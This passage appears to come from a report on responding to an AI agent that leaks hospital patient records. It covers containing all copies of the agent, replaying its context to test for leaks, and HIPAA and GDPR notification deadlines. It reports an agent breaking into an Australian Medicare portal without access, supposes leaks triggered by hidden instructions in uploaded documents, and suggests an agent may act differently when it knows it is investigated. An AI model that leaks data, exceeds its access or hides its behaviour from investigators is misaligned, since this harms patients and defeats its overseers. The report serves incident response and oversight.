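Copies of an agent run on the same model with the same instructions, so a tendency that made one copy leak is present in the others and may make them leak in similar cases. A copy that has not leaked so far may simply not have met such a case, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it is different. Human employees have different histories and debts, so a hospital that dismisses one clerk for selling records has little reason to suspect the others.

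If a hidden instruction in one patient's uploaded document prompted the leak, only the copies of the agent that read the document are affected. But staff won't know the cause on the first day, so they should stop every copy and restart some later if the evidence allows. Other hospitals may use the same model, which is a reason to tell its developer quickly.

Investigators can repeat an agent's decision, which they can't do with a human suspect. They can give the saved context to the same model in an isolated system, run it several hundred times, and see how often it leaks. They can then remove the uploaded document or change the instructions and see whether the rate falls. If the leak never recurs, the agent may have recognised that it was being investigated. Before restarting the agent, the hospital should remove the free choice that carried the signal, because this blocks that route whether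 or not anyone finds the motive.

### Notification deadlines

The hospital must also tell the people affected and the authorities. Under HIPAA's Breach Notification Rule and the GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, the deadlines are:

| Law | Whom to notify | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIPAA | Affected patients | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 calendar days of discovery |
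| HIPAA | HHS, for 500 or more patients | The same as for patients |
| HIPAA | HHS, for fewer than 500 patients | Within 60 days of the end of the calendar year |
| HIPAA | News media, for more than 500 residents of one state | The same as for patients |
| GDPR | The data protection authority | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| GDPR | Affected people, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |

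The estimate of the loss therefore affects the HIPAA deadline. With 400 patients, the hospital could wait until the new year to tell HHS, but with 8,000 it would have 60 days and would probably have to tell the media as well. It does not automatically have to notify all 8,000, because the agent had permission to read their records. HIPAA presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the disclosure compromised the information. The hospital's lawyers would need to decide how this applies to patients whose forms might contain a hidden signal.

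The deadlines for reporting a breach also start at different points. The GDPR counts from when an organisation becomes aware of the breach. HIPAA counts from when the hospital knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence, so poor monitoring does not extend the deadline.

#### Changes in 2026

The US changes in 2026 do not appear to alter these deadlines. HHS issued a new HIPAA Privacy Rule in November, but *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) describes its aims as better coordination of care and stronger rights for patients over their own information. HHS has also taken a planned update of HIPAA's security requirements off its current agenda, delaying the update until at least July 2027, according to *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (EHR Association, 2026).

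A 2022 law known as CIRCIA will set a separate deadline for organisations that run critical infrastructure, which will have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, but which organisations it will cover was still open, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026).

The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline for notifying the authority of a breach from 72 to 96 hours, and requiring notice only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk. At present, an organisation must notify unless a risk is unlikely (LexBlog (2025) compares the two wordings). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, also supports 96 hours in the negotiating position it adopted on 21 October 2026. The change is not yet law, so the 72-hour deadline still applies (Diario Sabemos,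 *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). Progress may be slow, because a split in the European Parliament's largest political group has paused work there, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv.

### Late notice: the Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The case shows how slowly news of an agent's misconduct can reach the organisation it affects. We can learn little from it about how to contain an agent that is authorised to read the data, because this agent had no valid access. OpenAI later wrote that the agent got in "without a private account or password".

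OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government released to parliament:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from another agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past runs |
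| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and criticised the delay and the choice of a general mailbox (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have responded better.

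The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records or personal information, so the breach might not have required notification under the GDPR or HIPAA even if those laws had covered the portal. Their deadlines are still a useful comparison. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The 29 days far exceed the GDPR's 72 hours but are within HIPAA's outer limit of 60 days. The first 54 days would not have counted towards the GDPR's deadline, because OpenAI was not yet aware of the breach.

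Services Australia has also been slow to report its own breaches. It notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches between the financial years 2018–19 and 2024–25, and it reported 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of them, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

If an outside company hosts the hospital's model, that company may discover a problem with the agent before the hospital does. HIPAA generally gives a supplier that handles patient data up to 60 days to report a breach to the hospital. The hospital should set a much shorter limit in the contract, perhaps 24 hours, and give the supplier a phone number that someone answers at night.
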